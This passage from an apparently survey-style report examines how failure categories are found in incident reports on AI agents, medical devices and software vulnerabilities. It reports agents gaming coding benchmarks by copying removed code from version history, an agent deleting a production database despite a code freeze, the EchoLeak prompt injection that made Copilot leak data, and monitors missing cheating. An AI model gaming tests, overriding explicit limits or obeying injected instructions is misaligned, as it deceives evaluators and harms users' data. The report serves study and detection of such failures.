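*ProbeLLM* (2026), which describes a tool for finding weaknesses in language models, addresses this problem by embedding each question together with the model's output and the result of checking it. Two chemistry questions can then have dissimilar embeddings if the model got them wrong in different ways. An incident database could similarly embed only the part of a narrative that describes what went wrong, but a person or a program would first have to extract that part.

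### Summarising before grouping

Language models can do that separation. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, derived failure categories for robots from recordings of their failures. Nobody had written a narrative, so a model produced one:

1. A program selects images from before and after the failure and drops near-duplicates.
2. A model that can interpret images describes what happened and proposes a cause.
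3. A language model sorts these explanations into categories. It repeats this with differently worded instructions and merges the results into one list.
4. The language model assigns each failure to the categories that fit, or flags it as an outlier if none does.

The researchers tested this on kitchen robots, for which experts had already defined eight kinds of failure. A language model scored how closely the discovered categories matched the experts'. The merged list covered all eight, with a coverage score of 1.00, while single runs averaged 0.90. BERTopic, a tool that groups texts by their embeddings, scored 0.63 on the same explanations. It mostly sorted the failures by what the robot was cooking or washing. One of its groups had the keywords "water", "mug", "pot" and "sink", and another had "egg", "bowl", "pan" and "potato".

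Step 4 comes close to the novelty flag that the AIID system lacks. Gupta and colleagues suggest that outliers may be rare, ambiguous or previously unseen failures, but they did not measure how many were new. They found that embeddings were poor at assigning failures to categories. Choosing the category with the highest cosine similarity gave an F1 of 32%, compared with 86% when a language model read the category descriptions, so a low similarity score is probably a weak sign of novelty too.

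The explanations themselves can be wrong. A second model judged that 76% of them agreed with the experts' account of the cause for the simulated kitchen failures, but only 57% did for real robots. Grouping doesn't correct wrong explanations, and several similar ones could form a convincing category of failures that never happened.

The categories were still useful. For a robot that navigated offices, the method found groups of collisions with thin objects and featureless walls. Extra training in places with those features cut the failure rate from 46% to 18%, while the same amount of data from random places cut it only to 34%. Researchers had already identified several of these problems by hand, so the method largely rediscovered them.

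### What the 2026 studies found

The best candidate for a discovery ahead of the experts comes from transcripts of AI agents at work, not from incident reports. Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026), in *Hodoscope*, describe a tool that looks for behaviour that is unusually common in one group of transcripts. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for why. The tool leaves out names of files and projects, so that the same behaviour in two projects gets nearly the same summary. It then embeds the summaries and places them on a two-dimensional map. For each point p on the map, it calculates:

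difference for group g at p = density of g's actions at p − average density of the other groups' actions at p

A person then reads a few actions from the areas where the difference is large. The tool doesn't decide whether a behaviour is bad.

Zhong and colleagues used it to compare AI models on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite code that the testers have removed from a project. One model, MiniMax-M2.5, had a distinctive cluster of actions in which it searched the project's version history. The testers had left the original code there, and the model was copying it. Nobody had reported this flaw in the test. After the maintainers fixed it, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each.

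This was a real discovery, but of a known failure in a new setting. Researchers had reported in 2025 that agents found answers in the version history of SWE-bench, another coding test. A taxonomy with a code for that trick would also cover the Commit0 case.

The tool also rediscovered two known problems. Across all three cases, it greatly reduced the number of actions someone had to read before reaching the first clear example of cheating:

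| Test | With the tool | Without the summaries | In random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| ImpossibleBench, where only cheating can succeed | 4 | 8 | 91 |
| SWE-bench | 3 | 31 | 29 |

The researchers counted these examples with rules written for cheating they could already describe. The table therefore measures how quickly the tool finds known kinds of cheating. A reviewer who didn't know what to look for might read the first example and move on.

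The method needs a suitable comparison, because no group stands out if every model cheats equally often. Zhong and colleagues also warn that a behaviour seen in only one or a few transcripts may not form a visible cluster. A single report of a new failure in an incident database could therefore easily go unnoticed.

Other studies from 2026 produced many descriptions of failures without showing that they were new to experts. *ProbeAgent* (2026) reports 536 descriptions derived from 1,244 agent failures. In one, the agent keeps planning to take a step but never takes it. In another, it keeps researching until the run ends and never creates the requested file. The broad category "instruction violation" contained 107 separate groups, which shows how much variety a single code could hide. But people who build agents would probably recognise many of these failures.

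Two researchers working by hand produced a much shorter list for *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026). They independently coded 150 incidents in systems with several AI components, without a fixed list of categories, and merged their codes into 23 failure modes. That is about 6.5 incidents per failure mode, compared with 2.3 failures per description in *ProbeAgent*. The number of "new" failures a study reports depends heavily on how finely it divides them.

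Work on AI incident narratives is less advanced. Sidhu and colleagues call the analysis of AI incidents "nascent" and cite a 2024 demonstration by Mylius in which language models inferred possible causes from incident reports. None of these studies shows a program finding a failure mode in AI incident narratives before experts had named it.

### When the model gets a list

Many projects use language models to fill in a fixed list instead. In *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, GPT-4.1 extracted a set of attributes from 1,841 reports on AI-enabled medical devices. This is much faster than reading the reports, but the output has no place for a problem outside those attributes. A language model that has to choose from a taxonomy reproduces the taxonomy's gaps, even when it processes the narrative accurately. An "other" option lets it mark that nothing fits,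 but that label doesn't describe what happened.

In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) instead extended an existing list, an MIT taxonomy of ways to reduce AI risks. They used a language model to study how organisations responded to AI incidents in 9,705 entries from AIID and two other collections, and added types of response that the taxonomy lacked. The added types were common, so a model restricted to the original list would have missed or mislabelled many responses.

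A model can overlook an unfamiliar problem even when it isn't working from a formal list of failure types. Zhong and colleagues showed Claude Opus 4.6 an agent's search of the version history in SWE-bench, and Claude called the search "a routine investigation step". It recognised the problem only after reading a report that described the exploit.

Showing a model examples of cheating can help it detect other cases, but can also make it miss more of them. The same researchers gave several models six examples of cheating that their tool had found, and asked them to judge other transcripts. Two older models improved, but GPT-5.4-mini got worse. With the cut-off set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs, it caught 86% of the cheating without the examples and 58% with them. The researchers suggest that the examples may have made it focus too much on those particular tricks.

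One way to avoid this is to describe failures first and classify them later. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), a study of how AI agents fail at working out the laws of simulated worlds, a language model first writes a short description of each failure. It assigns categories in a separate pass, which researchers can repeat with a different taxonomy without rereading transcripts of 10,000 lines or more. The paper warns that a single main category "forces a pick" when two weaknesses contributed to a failure. The description can also omit a detail that a new taxonomy needs, so the full transcript is worth keeping.

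### Checking a discovery

Someone who finds a promising group should first reread the original reports, not just the summaries, to check that they describe the same failure and that no existing code fits. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a language model a practical rule for the first check, which is that two incidents belong to the same failure mode if preventing one would also prevent the other. By this rule, an agent that deletes data during a freeze and one that deletes data after misreading a file path are different failures, because locking the live database during freezes would stop only the first. The instructions also call for a confidence score below 0.7 when a failure rests mainly on the model's own inference.

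Sometimes people can test the explanation directly by removing the supposed cause. Scores dropped after the Commit0 repair, which is much stronger evidence than the cluster was.

A group should also reappear when the analysis is repeated. Topic models start from random values, so the same reports can end up in different topics on the next run. Paradis and colleagues tried three tools for displaying topics, and none measured how much the topics changed between runs. Zhong and colleagues ran their analysis ten times, each time with a random half of the actions. *FailureScope* (2026), which groups test questions by which AI models fail them, shuffled each model's results 1,000 times to check whether its groups could be due to chance. The real groups were far more distinct than the shuffled ones. Neither check shows that a group is meaningful, since a program can reliably group reports by an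 irrelevant detail, such as what the robot was cooking.

That requires experts to judge the groups without knowing which answer the researchers hope for. The test of vigiGroup, in which assessors tried to spot the report that didn't belong, is a good example. Studies of AI failures often use a language model as the judge instead, as Gupta and colleagues did. This is cheaper, but if similar models write the explanations, form the groups and score the results, they may all make the same mistakes.

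The most demanding check is to run a method on old data and see whether it would have found something that people discovered later. In *Identifying Emerging Safety Threats Through Topic Modeling*, Paradis, Kazman and colleagues (2021) did this with COVID-19 by applying topic models to all ASRS reports from 2020 and linking similar topics into timelines. The leading words in some timelines clearly referred to the pandemic, and those timelines contained over 70% of the 1,213 COVID-19 reports that ASRS analysts had identified by hand. The main advantage over counting codes is that no one had to give the program a COVID-19 label first.

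But the researchers knew what they were looking for when they picked out the timelines. The pandemic also brought distinctive new words, while the Replit deletion involved ordinary ones such as "database" and "delete". The 70% figure doesn't show whether the topic would have stood out before analysts noticed the pandemic themselves.

A similar test for AI could use only incident reports from before December 2025, when OWASP published its "Rogue Agents" category, and ask people who hadn't seen that list to interpret the groups. The language model would also have to predate the category, or it might reproduce the category from its training data. Zhong and colleagues provide some reassurance. When they repeated their analysis with a summariser and an embedding model from 2024, which were older than the Commit0 test and the agents in the other two cases, a reviewer would still have reached the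 first clear example of cheating within about four actions.

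## What narratives leave out

Programs that search or group narratives can use only the text. A detail gets into the text only if the writer noticed it, understood that it mattered and was willing to mention it. Lemkin's account of the Replit deletion was good in all three respects, but he saw only the agent's messages and their effects, and presumably not everything the model was processing when it ran the command.

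Structured fields can fill some of these gaps because every reporter gets the same questions, such as which version of the software was running. The best evidence on how much narratives omit comes from AI medical devices, because regulators already have hundreds of reports about them.

### Reports on AI-enabled medical devices

Even finding these reports is hard. In *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence*, Ong, Kale and colleagues (2026) describe searching databases in the European Union, Australia and the United States. Most had no tag for AI, so the researchers started with devices they knew about and looked for others in the same product classes. A yes-or-no field would have saved much of this work, though they warn that marketing may influence what manufacturers say about AI in their products.

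*From model failure to system harm*, a review of AI safety in healthcare, cites a study of 266 MAUDE reports about devices that use machine learning. Two researchers independently read each narrative, classified the consequences and picked out the main problem. Actual harm appeared in 16% of the reports, and another 66% described a hazard that could have caused harm in other circumstances. The researchers also separated problems with the device from problems with how someone used it:

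| Main problem | Reports | Share that described harm to a patient |
|---|---|---|
| The device | 248 | 13% |
| Its use | 18 | 56% |

Use problems were about four times as likely to involve harm, but there were only 18 of them, so the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 2.5 to 7. The researchers found this by reading narratives, which counts in favour of free text. But they could not verify the accounts or tell where in a chain of algorithms a fault had arisen. Only 25 reports were mainly about an algorithm's errors. A single model of mammography machine accounted for 184 reports, most of them about mechanical trouble such as a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly.

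In five of the reports, people having a heart attack got a normal reading from a consumer heart monitor. The monitor detects certain irregular rhythms but not heart attacks, so the manufacturer blamed the users. One user wrote that the device "said nothing was wrong". Whether a report describes this as a device failure depends on who writes it, and manufacturers write nearly all MAUDE reports.

Many narratives don't make clear whether the AI was involved. Handley and colleagues (2024) read 429 reports and judged 25.2% potentially related to AI. Another 34.5% had too little information to tell whether AI had contributed. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI devices (reprinted in Tuoi Tre News as *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, 2026). At least 115 of them mentioned problems with software,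 algorithms or programming. Some of the rest must concern broken parts, and others may describe software faults that the writer mistook for something else.

One reporter did blame the algorithm, in a prenatal ultrasound program that mislabeled parts of a fetus. Anyone trained to read the image could see that mistake. Medtronic's heart monitors drew at least 16 reports of missed abnormal rhythms or pauses. After reviewing the episodes, Medtronic told Reuters that its device had missed only one abnormal rhythm and that some of the other incidents came from the way data was displayed, but it declined to explain fully what had happened in each. A doctor who sees no warning on the screen can't tell whether the device failed to detect the problem or failed to display it, so the narrative would be much the same in either case.

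The largest of these studies also found gaps in the boxes. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, started from a list of about 950 AI devices and ended up with 823, linked to 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. Basic facts were missing more often than in reports on other devices:

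| Field | Missing for AI devices | Missing for devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 21.9% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

The missing locations matter more for AI than for a hip implant, because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients.

Babic and colleagues also found codes that conflicted with the narratives. Both reports filed as deaths concerned users of the glucose monitor whose deaths, according to the narratives, were unrelated to it. This is the reverse of the misfiled deaths that Lalani and colleagues found. In another case, a heart analysis wrongly cleared a patient who later needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer filed an injury report, then traced the mistake to a human analyst, not the software. The form had no field for how the analyst and the software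 worked together, and Babic and colleagues criticise the database for not tracking this.

### Failures that no single case shows

Even a perfect account of one patient would miss some AI failures. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still have been right, since one in five such patients should be healthy. Now suppose it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease. About 20 should have been healthy, and 70 is far too many to be chance, so the device is badly miscalibrated. But none of the 70 cases, taken alone, shows a malfunction that someone could report.

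Narratives hide uneven error rates in the same way. A tool might miss 5% of cancers in one group of patients and 15% in another, but each missed cancer would lead to the same sort of narrative. To compare the groups, an analyst also needs to know how many cancers the tool caught in each, and people don't file incident reports about correct results.

Babic and colleagues want manufacturers to report every three months on changes that individual reports can't capture:

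- **Concept drift**, where the relationship between a patient's characteristics and the outcome changes. A tool built for general admissions might be moved to an intensive care unit, where the same test result means something different.
- **Covariate shift**, where the patients themselves change. A glucose tool developed with obese younger men might be used on older men who aren't obese.
- **Instability**, where similar patients get very different results. A skin cancer tool that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin could raise more false alarms for pale patients.

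Manufacturers would flag major changes to the training data or the conditions of use, compare pairs of similar patients, and break down performance by demographic group. Some changes would still go unreported because manufacturers wouldn't know about them.

The American Hospital Association also wants changes to the incident form. In comments to the FDA, it complained that the reporting tool has categories only for malfunction, injury and death, and none specific to AI (RAPS, *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*). The association overlooked the much more detailed IMDRF codes on the same reports, and even a better code for drift would be of little use to a doctor who has seen only one wrong result.

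Device makers' associations replied that existing quality rules already require companies to monitor feedback and handle complaints. But complaints, like incident reports, depend on someone noticing a problem. Olympus, which makes endoscopes, made a better argument, that manufacturers already collect device logs and other data from real use. Those could reveal drift, but mainly to the manufacturer. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls for active surveillance using data from routine healthcare, with MAUDE as a supplement. That seems right for drift and uneven error rates, because routine data includes the cases where the device worked.

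### What happened inside an agent

With AI agents, the missing information often concerns one event and exists only in the agent's logs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods from aviation and other safety-critical fields to trace an incident through three groups of causes. They also list the records an investigator needs for each:

| Group of causes | Example | Records that help to identify it |
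|---|---|---|
| System: how developers trained and built the agent | A filter fails to catch a malicious instruction | Logs from each software component, system documentation, records of changes |
| Context: the task, the tools and the available information | The agent has more access than the task requires | User prompts, web pages and other outside text, tool versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive: how the agent handled the task | The agent overlooks an instruction | The model's written reasoning, its responses and its actions |

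The model's reasoning, responses and actions can help with all three groups. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" for observable flaws in behaviour, without assuming that agents think as people do. They divide these flaws into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action.

Lemkin's account of the Replit deletion is compatible with several kinds of failure. The warnings may have dropped out of the text the model was processing, which would be a failure of observation. The model may have had the warnings but not classed its command as a change, which would be a failure of understanding. Or it may have classed the command as a violation of the freeze and run it anyway, which would be a failure of decision-making. In each case the user sees eleven warnings and then a deletion, but the repairs differ. Keeping the warnings in the model's input would help with the first failure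 but not the third. The agent's later explanation can't settle which failure occurred, because the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

Ezell and colleagues encounter the same problem with EchoLeak, a flaw in the Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant that researchers found and Microsoft then fixed. An email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Public accounts explain the attack, but not whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for the user's or recognised them as malicious but followed them anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and documentation of Microsoft's defences.

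Logs don't always show why a model failed, either. A model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that produced its answer. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering. Even with access to all its own records, OpenAI could only hypothesize that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, had combined badly.

The logs may also have been deleted by the time anyone investigates. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. Some approved customers of Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements that the companies would store nothing. An incident reported six weeks later could therefore have a narrative but no logs. Ezell and colleagues recommend including the exact model version, basic facts about the tools and redacted logs in the report. They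 also recommend that developers keep the complete logs for a limited period, and for longer when an agent does something risky, such as spending a user's money.

### Why reports can't give rates

NASA warns users of its Aviation Safety Reporting System that voluntary reports can't show how common a problem is. Pilots and controllers decide what to report, and nobody knows what share of events they leave out. If 50 crews each report misunderstanding a clearance, it happened at least 50 times, but the true number could be 60 or 6,000.

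MAUDE has this problem even though manufacturers must report, because manufacturers often depend on other people to tell them about an event. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* gives several reasons why manufacturers don't hear: people fail to connect the event with a device, don't know how to report it, or work where reporting is unusual. AI probably makes the first reason more common. Babic and colleagues add a case nobody would think to report, in which doctors find a diagnostic tool unhelpful and stop looking at it.

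MAUDE's counts aren't a reliable minimum, because the FDA sometimes receives several reports about one incident. Duplicates can also distort the results of a program that groups similar narratives, because five accounts of one event look much like accounts of five similar events. Grouping reports by event, as the AI Incident Database does, avoids some of these problems.

Even a complete count of incidents would not give a rate unless we also knew how many times people used the product. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters*, a study of heart devices, notes that MAUDE doesn't record the number of uses, so the share of reports that mention a stroke isn't a patient's risk of having one.

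Reports about TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, can't establish whether it became riskier, because they don't include how often surgeons used it. According to the Reuters investigation, the FDA received eight reports about TruDi in roughly three years, and at least 100 in the four years or so after the manufacturer added AI in 2021. The rate rose from fewer than three reports a year to about 25. If surgeons also used the system nine times as often, the risk per operation may not have changed. Two patients who had strokes are suing, and lawsuits and news stories can prompt people to report events they would otherwise have ignored, as the Danish documentary about HPV vaccines seems to have done. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns TruDi, says the reports show only that the system was in use when something went wrong.

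Recording the number of operations in each period and the software version in each report would make the comparison much fairer. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of radiology AI devices had received software updates, so two reports about the same product may concern different versions of the software.

Structured records can give rates when they cover every product, not just those that failed. The same review cites a study in which 43 of 903 authorised AI devices, or 4.8%, had been recalled. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, which also covers 903 devices, found a higher risk of recall among those with no public information about supporting clinical studies. Accounts of the recalled devices alone could not have shown this. Counts of reports are much less complete. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared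 Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found 489 adverse events, all involving only 36 devices, about 5% of those it examined. The other 95% may be safe, little used or poorly monitored. Babic and colleagues mention a patient-monitoring platform with only two reports, but in both an emergency alert had failed to reach the intended staff.

### What writers hold back

A company may not want to write down everything it knows about an incident. Ezell and colleagues say that uncertainty about legal liability discourages organisations from documenting and sharing incidents. A detail that would help an engineer, such as "the filter had not been tested on emails", could also help someone suing the company. Privacy law and confidentiality agreements can prevent a company from keeping or sharing prompts and logs, which may contain users' personal information.

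Regulators may then allow companies to remove the narrative before publication. In the United States, companies must report certain crashes involving automated driving to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Under the June 2025 rules, they can claim confidentiality for three fields, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on SGO Extension* (2026): the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions the system was designed for, and the narrative. Consumer Reports objects that the narrative is valuable for understanding how a crash occurred. If all three fields are withheld, outside researchers can still count crashes but lose most of their chance of spotting a new failure.

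NHTSA has also reduced duplicate reports: according to a notice in the Federal Register, several companies no longer have to report the same crash unless they have different information. This makes crashes easier to count, but a company has to judge whether its information is different, and a second account is most useful when it contradicts the first. *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions* warns that access to data also affects the reports. A company whose cars transmit data after a crash will probably hear about more crashes than one that relies on drivers to call, so it could look more dangerous.

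### The cost of reading, and empty boxes

Narratives also take a lot of work to use. Ong and colleagues found the search for AI device reports "highly burdensome", because they had to adapt it to each database, screen reports by hand and then analyse only a sample. The language processing they tried was not accurate enough. Simple keyword searches make mistakes that a checkbox would avoid. The catheter study could not detect negation, so a narrative stating that the patient did not have a stroke could count as a stroke. Newer language models greatly reduce the work of reading and handle negation far better, but they can't recover details that nobody recorded, such as the software version.

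Adding a field doesn't guarantee an answer, however. Kenner (2026), in *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm*, describes a study in *The BMJ* of summary reports to the FDA, each of which covers several events. In 57% of the reports, the manufacturer described an event "without identified device or use problem", and in 38% it chose "insufficient information" for the device problem. In 11%, it wrongly entered the number of events as one, which left nearly 12,000 events out of the count.

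## What "other" reveals, and how to estimate what the list is missing

"Insufficient information", which manufacturers chose so often in those summary reports, is a residual code, as is "other". Coders pick "appropriate term not available" when they know what happened but the list has no code for it. They pick "insufficient information" when they don't know what happened, and a longer list wouldn't help. A plain "other" could mean either of these, or that the coder missed a suitable code.

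### What each residual code means

The IMDRF list keeps the cases apart. The consultancy Emergo by UL names four general codes that a coder can use when no specific device problem applies:

| Code | Term | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| A24 | Adverse event without an identified device or use problem | A specific code, if an investigation finds a problem |
| A25 | No apparent adverse event | Often nothing, as there may be no failure to describe |
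| A26 | Insufficient information | A specific code, once someone supplies the details |
| A27 | Appropriate term or code not available | A new code, once the IMDRF adds one |

The IMDRF coding guide shows how A26 should be used. A manufacturer hears that a ventilator was "inoperative" and that its log contained an error message. The manufacturer codes the message as a data problem and adds A26, because it doesn't yet know what "inoperative" means. When it learns that the ventilator kept restarting without starting up properly, it replaces A26 with "failure to power up". According to the guide, a manufacturer can code a report fully and correctly while knowing only the name of the device. A database can therefore have a code in every field and still contain very little about what went wrong.

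Follow-up of this kind would not remove A27. The IMDRF suggests that coders who regularly need it may have to request a new term.

By 2009 the FDA had replaced the plain "other" option for device reports with "no code available". It explained at the time that reporters had overused "other" and filled the data with noise. It expected anyone who chose the new code to propose a term as well.

The share of reports under A27 is worth tracking. If it rose from 1% to 4% after a new kind of product went on sale, the list would probably be out of date, even if nobody knew yet which categories it lacked. Emergo considers A24 to A27 too general for meaningful trends, which is true for anyone tracking a particular failure.

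### Inside a hospital's "other"

Hospital staff in the United States often report safety events under eight standard types, such as falls, medication and pressure ulcers, or under "other". American Data Network's *What is Patient Safety Event Reporting?* describes the events filed under "other" at hospitals that report to the company's patient safety organisation. These made up 43.56% of all events between April 2014 and May 2018. The company sells reporting software, so it has an interest in showing that hospitals need better analysis, but it did read the written accounts of the events.

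The company first divided "other" into 33 subcategories. The largest was "Other Other", at 20.56%, followed by "Specimens", at 16.03%. The company then made specimens a separate event type. Hospital staff had presumably known for decades that samples get lost or mislabeled, but the standard list had no type for these events.

Reviewers later read 500 randomly selected "Other Other" narratives from 2018 and judged that 346, or 69%, belonged in a more specific category. Most of this residual group was therefore miscoded. Any evidence of missing categories would have to be in the remaining 154 narratives. The company does not break these down, and some may have been too vague to classify.

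American Data Network emphasises that "other" was about three times as deadly as all the remaining types combined. It presents this once as a death rate and once as a number of deaths, but either way more than two thirds of the deaths were under "other". The design of the list explains much of this. The eight standard types had no obvious place for a medical emergency or an unexpected death, so both became subcategories of "other". Together with "Other Other", they accounted for about 82% of its deaths. Six of the seven deaths in the sample of 500 belonged in more specific categories, such as delayed treatment. These figures are a good reason to read "other" reports early, but weak evidence that the hospitals faced hazards nobody knew about.

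Reading thousands of residual reports takes a long time, and a topic model can help to choose where to start. Researchers have applied one to a large collection of patient safety reports and compared its topics with the event types that reporters had selected. They used entropy, which measures how widely a topic's reports are spread over the types:

entropy = −sum over all types of [the type's share of the topic × log₂(the type's share of the topic)]

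A topic has an entropy of 0 if all its reports have the same type, and 3 if they are spread evenly over eight types. Some topics matched existing types, but several did not. High entropy suggests that a type is missing but doesn't prove it, because a topic about night shifts would also be spread over many types. But the comparison makes good use of both parts of the report, since the narratives form the groups and the codes show which groups the list already covers.

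### Inside a software database's "other"

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD) is the US government's catalogue of security flaws in software. Each record has a free-text description and should also have a weakness type from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a list maintained by the non-profit MITRE. *Cryptographic Keywords in NVD* (Stanek, 2024) explains the two labels the NVD uses for flaws without a specific type. "Noinfo" is for flaws with too little information to classify, and "Other" is for weaknesses outside the selection of types the NVD uses.

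Anwar, Abusnaina and colleagues (2020), in *Cleaning the NVD*, examined about 107,200 records from May 2018. Nearly a third had no specific type:

| Label | Records | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| Other | 26,312 | 25% |
| Noinfo | 7,566 | 7% |
| None | 1,293 | 1% |

The researchers searched the descriptions for the names and numbers of weakness types. They found a specific type for 1,732 of the "Other" records, but for only 14 of those with "Noinfo" or no label. In one "Other" record from 2007, an evaluator's comment named the weakness, an infinite loop, and gave its number in MITRE's list.

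The evaluator evidently knew what the flaw was, and most likely chose the label because the NVD's selection didn't include that type. According to the NVD, its analysts had only 19 types to choose from until July 2016, when the selection became much broader. MITRE's *Weaknesses for Simplified Mapping of Published Vulnerabilities* describes the selection as incomplete by design. An "Other" in this database therefore means that the short list lacks a matching type, though the full list may well have one. Someone looking for unknown weaknesses would need to check the full list first.

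By the third quarter of 2024, the two residual labels covered 15.1% of newly published records, according to Stanek. The broader selection probably helped reduce this share. The comparison with 2018 is rough, though, because the 2018 figure covers two decades of records.

Stanek also searched almost 58,000 descriptions for 31 terms related to cryptography, such as "password" and "certificate". Records labelled "Noinfo" produced 413 matches, more than any specific weakness type, followed by improper certificate validation with 298. A description can thus show that a flaw concerns passwords even if it doesn't explain what the programmers did wrong. That may be enough to decide which records to investigate further.

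### Why a small "other" proves little

Having few reports under "other" may mean that a list is good, or that its coders choose a poorly fitting category rather than admit that nothing fits. Some rules encourage them to do this. CISMeF's *Appropriate Device Problem Term/Code Not Available*, an entry in a French medical catalogue, reproduces the FDA's instruction that coders must not use this code unless no other code is feasible. In reporting software described in Oracle's *Enter information on the IMDRF code*, the text field for a missing term stays disabled until the user ticks a box to indicate that they think the incident "is unique and a suitable IMDRF term is missing".

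These obstacles are understandable after the FDA's experience with "other", but a coder in a hurry can avoid them by choosing a nearby code. The wording about uniqueness is also unfortunate, because the second and third reports of a new failure are not unique, even though the list still has no term for them.

A poorly fitting code is hard to spot because it looks like any other code. *How Reliable Are NVD CWE Labels?* (2026) describes a flaw that the NVD had labelled "missing authentication". The software did authenticate its users, but it linked them to identities incorrectly. A better type existed, so this was a miscoding, but someone who saw only the label could not have told whether the coder had overlooked a better type or had none to choose.

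Disagreement between coders can be a warning. *Unveiling Hidden Links Between Unseen Security Entities* (2024) compared the NVD with the database of Red Hat, a software company. Of the flaws that had a weakness type in both databases, 44.3% had a different type in each. Some of these differences are harmless, because one database chose a general type and the other a more specific one.

The only reliable way to estimate what the list is missing is to reread a random sample from the whole database, including reports with specific codes. Of 1,000 reports, for example, 50 might be under "other", and reviewers might find that 15 of those fit no specific code. If the same is true of 3% of the remaining 950, that adds about 29 more, so roughly two thirds of the reports that the list fails to cover would be outside "other".

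### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Rereading can show which past incidents the list doesn't cover. To estimate how often future incidents will be of a type that hasn't appeared at all, analysts can use the Good-Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing:

chance that the next incident is of an unseen type ≈ types seen exactly once / total incidents

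If 14 types have each appeared once in 200 incidents, the chance is about 14/200, or 7%.

We can see why this works by imagining that any one of the 200 incidents had arrived last. Its type would have been new only if none of the other 199 shared it. This is true of 14 incidents, so 7% of the possible last incidents would have been of a new type.

The same reasoning can be written with probabilities. If a type has probability p, the chance that it is still unseen after N incidents is (1 − p)^N. Adding up over all types gives:

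- true chance of an unseen type, on average: sum of p(1 − p)^N
- Good-Turing estimate, on average: sum of p(1 − p)^(N − 1)

The terms differ only by a factor of 1 − p, which is close to 1 for rare types, and rare types make up most of what remains unseen.

An estimate from only 200 incidents is imprecise. If ten other types had appeared exactly twice, a standard approximation would give a 95% range of about 1% to 13%. The estimate also doesn't show how many types are missing or how harmful they are. The 7% could consist of 14 types that each cause one incident in 200, or of 700 types that each cause one in 10,000.

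The failure types have to come from the narratives. Incidents that fit no code have already been filed under "other" or a code that roughly fits, so counting codes would only tell an analyst how often to expect a listed code that nobody has used yet. To find out what the list lacks, analysts need to read a random sample of narratives and describe each failure in their own words before comparing the descriptions with the list. They should also merge reports about the same event, because duplicates could make a type that occurred once look common.

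The estimate also depends on how finely analysts divide the failures, as do the counts in *ProbeAgent* and *Compound AI System Reliability*. Narrower types usually raise the estimate because more of them contain only one incident. Two databases can be compared only if their analysts divide failures similarly.

### A taxonomy described as saturated

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) claims that its taxonomy is complete, and we can check that claim. It sorts 695 incidents from AIID and a similar archive, AIAAIC, into 12 ways in which the interaction between people and AI agents fails. The researchers began with short descriptions of 200 random incidents, then merged, split and redefined their categories in more than sixteen rounds.

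The researchers had found the incidents by searching for product names, tags and words such as "bot" in titles, so they also checked what the search had missed. They took a random 280 of the 2,775 records it had not picked up and found 23 that belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing categories, and they concluded that the taxonomy was saturated.

This is a useful test, but 23 incidents can't support such a strong conclusion. If a share q of the missed incidents needed a new category, the chance that 23 random ones would all fit the old categories is:

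(1 − q)^23

This equals 5% when q is about 12%, so at the usual 95% confidence level, up to about 12% of such incidents could need a new category. Lowering that limit below 5% would have required 59 incidents in a row without a new category, and lowering it below 1% would have required 299.

The 12% applies only to incidents that Wang and colleagues' search missed. The sample suggests that there are about 228 of these, so at most about 28 would lack a category, which is few compared with the 695 they had already coded. But the calculation assumes that a coder would recognise a bad fit, and people who have spent sixteen rounds refining a list may be too ready to see its categories in a new incident.

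The Good-Turing estimate for the finished taxonomy is zero, because even its smallest category contains 38 incidents. This is mostly a product of the method, since the researchers combined similar descriptions into broad categories and a failure seen only once was unlikely to get its own. The number of failures that appear only once in the first 200 descriptions would be more informative.

The categories are also broad, which makes saturation easier to reach. "Insufficient control" includes both the Replit deletion and an Alexa speaker that played music at full volume at 2 a.m. while its owner was out. In both cases the user could not restrain the system, so the grouping makes sense in a study of interaction. An engineer trying to prevent another deletion would want a much narrower code, and the test doesn't show whether a list of such codes would be close to complete.

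### When the technology changes

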